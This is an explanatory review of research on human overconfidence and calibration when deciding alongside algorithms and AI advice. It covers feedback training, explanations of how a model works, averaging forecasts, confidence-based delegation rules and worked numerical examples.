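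Stone and Opel compared two kinds of training in art history. Participants given feedback on their own performance became less overconfident but did not discriminate better, while those given information about the subject discriminated better but became more overconfident. Teaching people more about their work might therefore make them more inclined to overrule an algorithm, like the baseball experts who ignored a good rule.

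Information about a task improves discrimination partly by making people better at the task. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed some participants samples of European and American handwriting. These participants then identified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who had seen no samples. The second group was only guessing, so they had almost no basis for being more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

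Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested whether telling people after every answer if it was right improves their discrimination, or how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, 443 people judged 330 times whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the second, 75 people did a similar task for seven days, making 3,500 judgements each. About half of the participants received feedback. Feedback improved their calibration, but even after seven days it did not improve their discrimination or their ability to see which letter was more common.

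These results may not apply to all kinds of work. People have little to learn from a grid they see for half a second, but a doctor who finds out that she missed a fracture can look at the X-ray again. Haddara and Rahnev also measured calibration in an unusual way, by whether the more accurate participants were also more confident.

Practice without feedback can help too. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underrated themselves by an average of 14.5 points before a task and 6.3 points after it. The drop was significant even in the group that received no feedback.

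An example shows how much calibration training could achieve. Suppose a person has 100 cases to decide, and an algorithm is right on 75% of them, both among those she finds easy and among those she finds hard. She feels sure about 60 cases, reports 95% confidence in them, and gets 48 right. She reports 80% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right. Because her confidence is always above 75%, she decides every case herself and gets 68 right.

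After training, she puts her confidence at 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, which matches her accuracy. She now delegates the 40 cases in the second group, and the algorithm gets 30 of them right, so the total correct rises to 78. To do better, she would have to learn something about the cases themselves. Suppose she notices that 15 of the 60 cases she felt sure about are of a type she usually gets wrong, and that she was right on only 6 of them. If she delegates those as well, the total rises to about 83.

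### Training people before they see an AI's advice

Sieck and Arkes found that people relied more on an equation after feedback made them less overconfident. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, later looked for the best way to calibrate people's confidence and tested whether it changed how they used an AI. Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

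The first experiment, with 241 people and no AI, compared three methods against a control group that used none of them. One group had to explain why the opposite answer might be right before they rated their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first judged 20 extra cases, learned the right answers, and saw a graph of their confidence against their accuracy.

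The first method resembles one from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, who asked people to list reasons for and against each possible answer. They suspected that people become too confident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. (Estimating how likely every outcome is, the exercise that made people more overconfident in Hu and Simmons's studies, doesn't require anyone to argue against her own answer.)

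Arguing for the opposite answer and receiving feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. All three groups were more accurate than the control group. People found arguing against themselves hard work, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their next experiment. The control group had the worst calibration but rated their confidence as more appropriate than the argument and feedback groups did, which suggests that asking people whether they are well calibrated doesn't help.

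In the next experiment, 117 people judged 20 cases. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. About half of the people had received the feedback training beforehand. The trained participants were better calibrated than the others and made fewer mistakes on cases the AI got right, but about as many on cases it got wrong. Their final accuracy was higher than both the untrained group's and the AI's 75%.

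This result is not clear evidence of complementarity, because the trained participants were already right on 78% of the cases before they saw the AI's answers, and their final accuracy was not significantly higher. The training had shown them 20 more cases with the right answers, so it probably taught them something about incomes as well as about themselves. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they were not significantly more likely than untrained people to end up with the right one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short training session made people more accurate, but weak evidence that better self-knowledge was the reason.

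The training did make participants more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by going with whichever answer had the higher confidence. They made fewer errors than untrained people where the AI's confidence was a good guide, but more where it was misleading because the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a well-calibrated AI produces many misleading cases. Ma and colleagues chose 20 cases so that the AI was right on nine of the ten where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low, which made its confidence misleading in seven.

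### Explaining how the algorithm works

People may also reassess their own knowledge when they see how an algorithm reaches its predictions. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn and colleagues tested this in two experiments with professionals. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the true price. The agents could delegate any of the predictions to an AI, but had to decide without seeing what it predicted. Some agents first saw graphs of how the AI's predictions changed with each characteristic of an apartment, such as living space or year of construction.

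| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error after delegation | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The difference in actual accuracy could be due to chance, so the explanation mainly made the agents less confident. It did not significantly change how accurate they thought the AI was. Better calibration accounts for an estimated 23% or so of the increase in delegation, and greater trust in the AI, which was measured separately, accounts for roughly 31%.

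Some of the fall in error came from delegating more often to a better forecaster. If the agents with explanations had delegated more but had the same average errors on kept and delegated apartments as the other group, the overall error would have fallen to about €290,000. It fell much further because their errors were smaller on both kinds of apartment, which suggests that they also made better choices about which ones to keep. However, a few expensive apartments can greatly affect an average in euros.

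The agents still did worse than the AI, which had an average error of €113,524 when it priced every apartment itself. Someone who expects to be within 10% of the right price 44% of the time, but manages it only about one time in seven, will still price too many apartments themselves instead of leaving them to the AI.

In the second experiment, 152 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Explanations reduced their average overestimation from 11.8 points to 4.2. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%. Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction, and von Zahn and colleagues had already tested which loans people tended to get right.

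| | Accuracy in the earlier test | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

The explanations lowered confidence more on the harder loans, so people's confidence reflected the difference in difficulty slightly better. The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, but the gap in accuracy was 34 points. People were already underconfident about the easier loans, and the explanations made them more so. The working-paper version of *Knowing (not) to know* warns that explanations may correct overconfidence but also lower confidence where people perform well. People who doubt themselves on such cases may delegate ones they would have got right, although delegation of the easier loans did not rise significantly in this experiment.

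Explanations lowered confidence mainly among participants who felt that the AI's approach differed from their own. Those who found it similar hardly changed their opinion of themselves. (The researchers did not assign people to these two groups, so they may have differed in other ways.)

When a person's approach differs from the AI's, she is right to doubt herself only if the AI's approach is better. The estate agents saw the same eight facts about each apartment as the AI, which was far more accurate, so their doubts were usually justified. But a loan officer who has good reason to consider something the AI ignores would notice the same kind of difference. If it makes her lose confidence, she may stop making the overrides that could improve on the algorithm.

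### Learning to correct the AI's confidence

Even someone who knows her own accuracy may be misled by an AI whose confidence is too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 rounds, the 200 participants watched moving dots of two colours for one second. They then saw the AI's answer to which colour had more dots, and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if their judgement was correct.

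The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time and varied how its confidence related to its accuracy across four groups. With the overconfident AI, for example, people did best if they rejected any answer the AI had less than about 75% confidence in.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
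|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident about as well as they learned to use the standard one. Many had trouble only when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

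Learning was unusually easy in the experiment because feedback was immediate and a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. Participants also had no good answer of their own to defend. Someone who disagrees with an AI at work has to judge both their own confidence and the AI's, and may wait months to find out whether they were right.

### Averaging the two forecasts

With all these methods, the person still decides when to overrule the algorithm. Under the second approach, she only gives her answer, and a fixed procedure determines how much weight it gets. Fügener and colleagues' algorithm similarly used its own scores to delegate images to people.

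The simplest procedure is to average the model's forecast with the person's. Blattberg and Hoch proposed this for business forecasts in 1990, giving the model and the manager equal weight. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner forecasts 140, and the company sells 125. The model is off by 25 units and the planner by 15, but the average of 120 is off by only 5. The planner's overconfidence does less harm than it would if her forecast replaced the model's, because averaging moves the result only halfway toward hers.

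If both forecasts are too low or both are too high, the average is worse than the better of the two. Had the company sold 150 units, the planner would have been off by 10 and the average by 30. Over many forecasts, let *B* be the better forecaster's average squared error, *W* the weaker one's, and *C* the average product of their errors. Then:

average squared error of the equal average = (*B* + *W* + 2*C*) / 4

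The average's squared error is lower than *B* only if *W* + 2*C* is less than 3*B*. Suppose the model's typical error is 10 units, the planner's is 14, and their errors are unrelated. Then *B* is 100, *W* is 196 and *C* is 0, so the average has a squared error of 74, or a typical error of about 8.6 units. If the planner's typical error is 20 units instead, *W* is 400 and the average's typical error is 11.2 units, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the planner a weight of 20% would reduce it to 8.9 units. A company can use equal weights without past data, but it needs past data to find out whether they help.

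Averaging also wastes some private information. In Meehl's example, the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema. A neighbour who has seen his broken leg might put the chance at 2%. The average is 46%, far better than the formula's forecast but far worse than the neighbour's.

### Correcting a person's confidence first

An overconfident person gives more extreme probabilities, so she pulls the average further than she should. If there is a record of her past forecasts, a program can correct them before it combines them with the algorithm's, as SAGE did for world events. One way to do this is with the formula that Li and Steyvers use to describe how people reinterpret an AI's confidence:

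corrected odds = *e*^*b* × (stated odds)^*w*

The program fits *b* and *w* to the record. A *b* other than 0 raises or lowers all the odds by the same factor, and a *w* below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

Suppose a bank employee's record gives *b* = 0 and *w* = 0.5, so the program takes the square root of her stated odds. If she gives a 90% chance that a payment is fraudulent, her odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 99% becomes about 91%, and 50% stays the same. Suppose the algorithm puts the chance of fraud at 20%. Averaging that equally with her stated 90% gives 55%, so the bank would treat the payment as fraudulent. Using her corrected 75% instead gives 47.5%, so the bank would let the payment through.

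The record has to contain outcomes and the probabilities she gave before she saw the algorithm's answer, because people's confidence tends to drift towards an AI's. It also has to be fairly long. Suppose 75% of the payments to which she gives a 90% chance of fraud really are fraudulent. With 20 such payments, the margin of error on that figure is about 19 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 8. The formula needs fewer cases than a separate correction at each level of confidence, because the program estimates only two numbers from the whole record.

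The correction fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. Someone who is well calibrated on ordinary card payments may be very overconfident about an unfamiliar type of fraud. She may also exaggerate once she learns that a program discounts her confidence, as some of Fügener and colleagues' participants may have claimed to be certain to keep their images. And some work, such as deciding bail, never produces the complete record that the correction needs.

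If the employee's stated probabilities are unrelated to which payments are fraudulent, the best value of *w* is 0, and the program replaces all of them with the same number.

### Following whoever is more confident

A program can also choose whichever answer has the higher confidence instead of mixing the two. In the last example, the employee is 90% confident that the payment is fraudulent, and the algorithm is 80% confident that it is not, so the program takes the employee's answer. After the correction lowers her confidence to 75%, the program takes the algorithm's answer.

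Overconfidence is especially harmful under this rule because it gives a person more of the decisions. Suppose the employee and the algorithm disagree about 100 payments, and the algorithm is right on 56 of them. If both are well calibrated, the employee might be more confident on 40 payments and right on 26 of those, while the algorithm is right on 42 of the other 60, so the rule gets 68 right. If she is overconfident, she might be more confident on 80 payments but right on only 36 of them. The algorithm is right on 12 of the other 20, so the rule gets 48 right, fewer than the 56 the program would get right by always following the algorithm.

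The program can compare two numbers without past data, but checking whether 80% means the same for both parties requires a record of each. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that even this check is not always enough, unless the program also learns from past cases how the two parties' answers and the truth vary together. The model that Steyvers and colleagues used to merge image labels did learn this.

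### Choosing what to show people

When a person must make the final decision, a system's designer can still choose what to show her. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best choice depends on the task. They had 100 students attempt ten visual puzzles that involved picking the missing part of a pattern. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. With help from an AI that was right on six of the ten, they were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

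Another 80 students answered ten logic questions from the law school entrance test, with a language model that also got six of the ten right.

| What students saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and its probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI's answer and its own explanation | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanations accepted 89% of its right answers. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, more often than any other group. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem, but that people have to translate it into shapes to use it on a visual one. But the two experiments also used different AI models. Each group had only 20 students, and the AI gave only four wrong answers to the logic questions, so the result may depend on how obvious the flaws in those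 four explanations were. No group answered the logic questions without an AI, so it is unclear whether the students did better than they would have alone.

Explanations can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In another of the researchers' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 49.8% but did not make them more confident. Seeing its explanation then made them more confident, though their accuracy was 48.8%. The estate agents, by contrast, became less confident when they saw how the AI worked. One possible reason is that they saw its general approach before they chose any answers, while the students saw an argument for one particular answer.

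On the visual puzzles, the most accurate method was a rule that did not use people's confidence. The rule took the AI's answer if the AI's highest probability was well above its second highest, and otherwise took the student's. This gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the same students' final answers. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles. It also requires an AI that is less confident when it is wrong. On the logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and the same rule would have accepted many of them.
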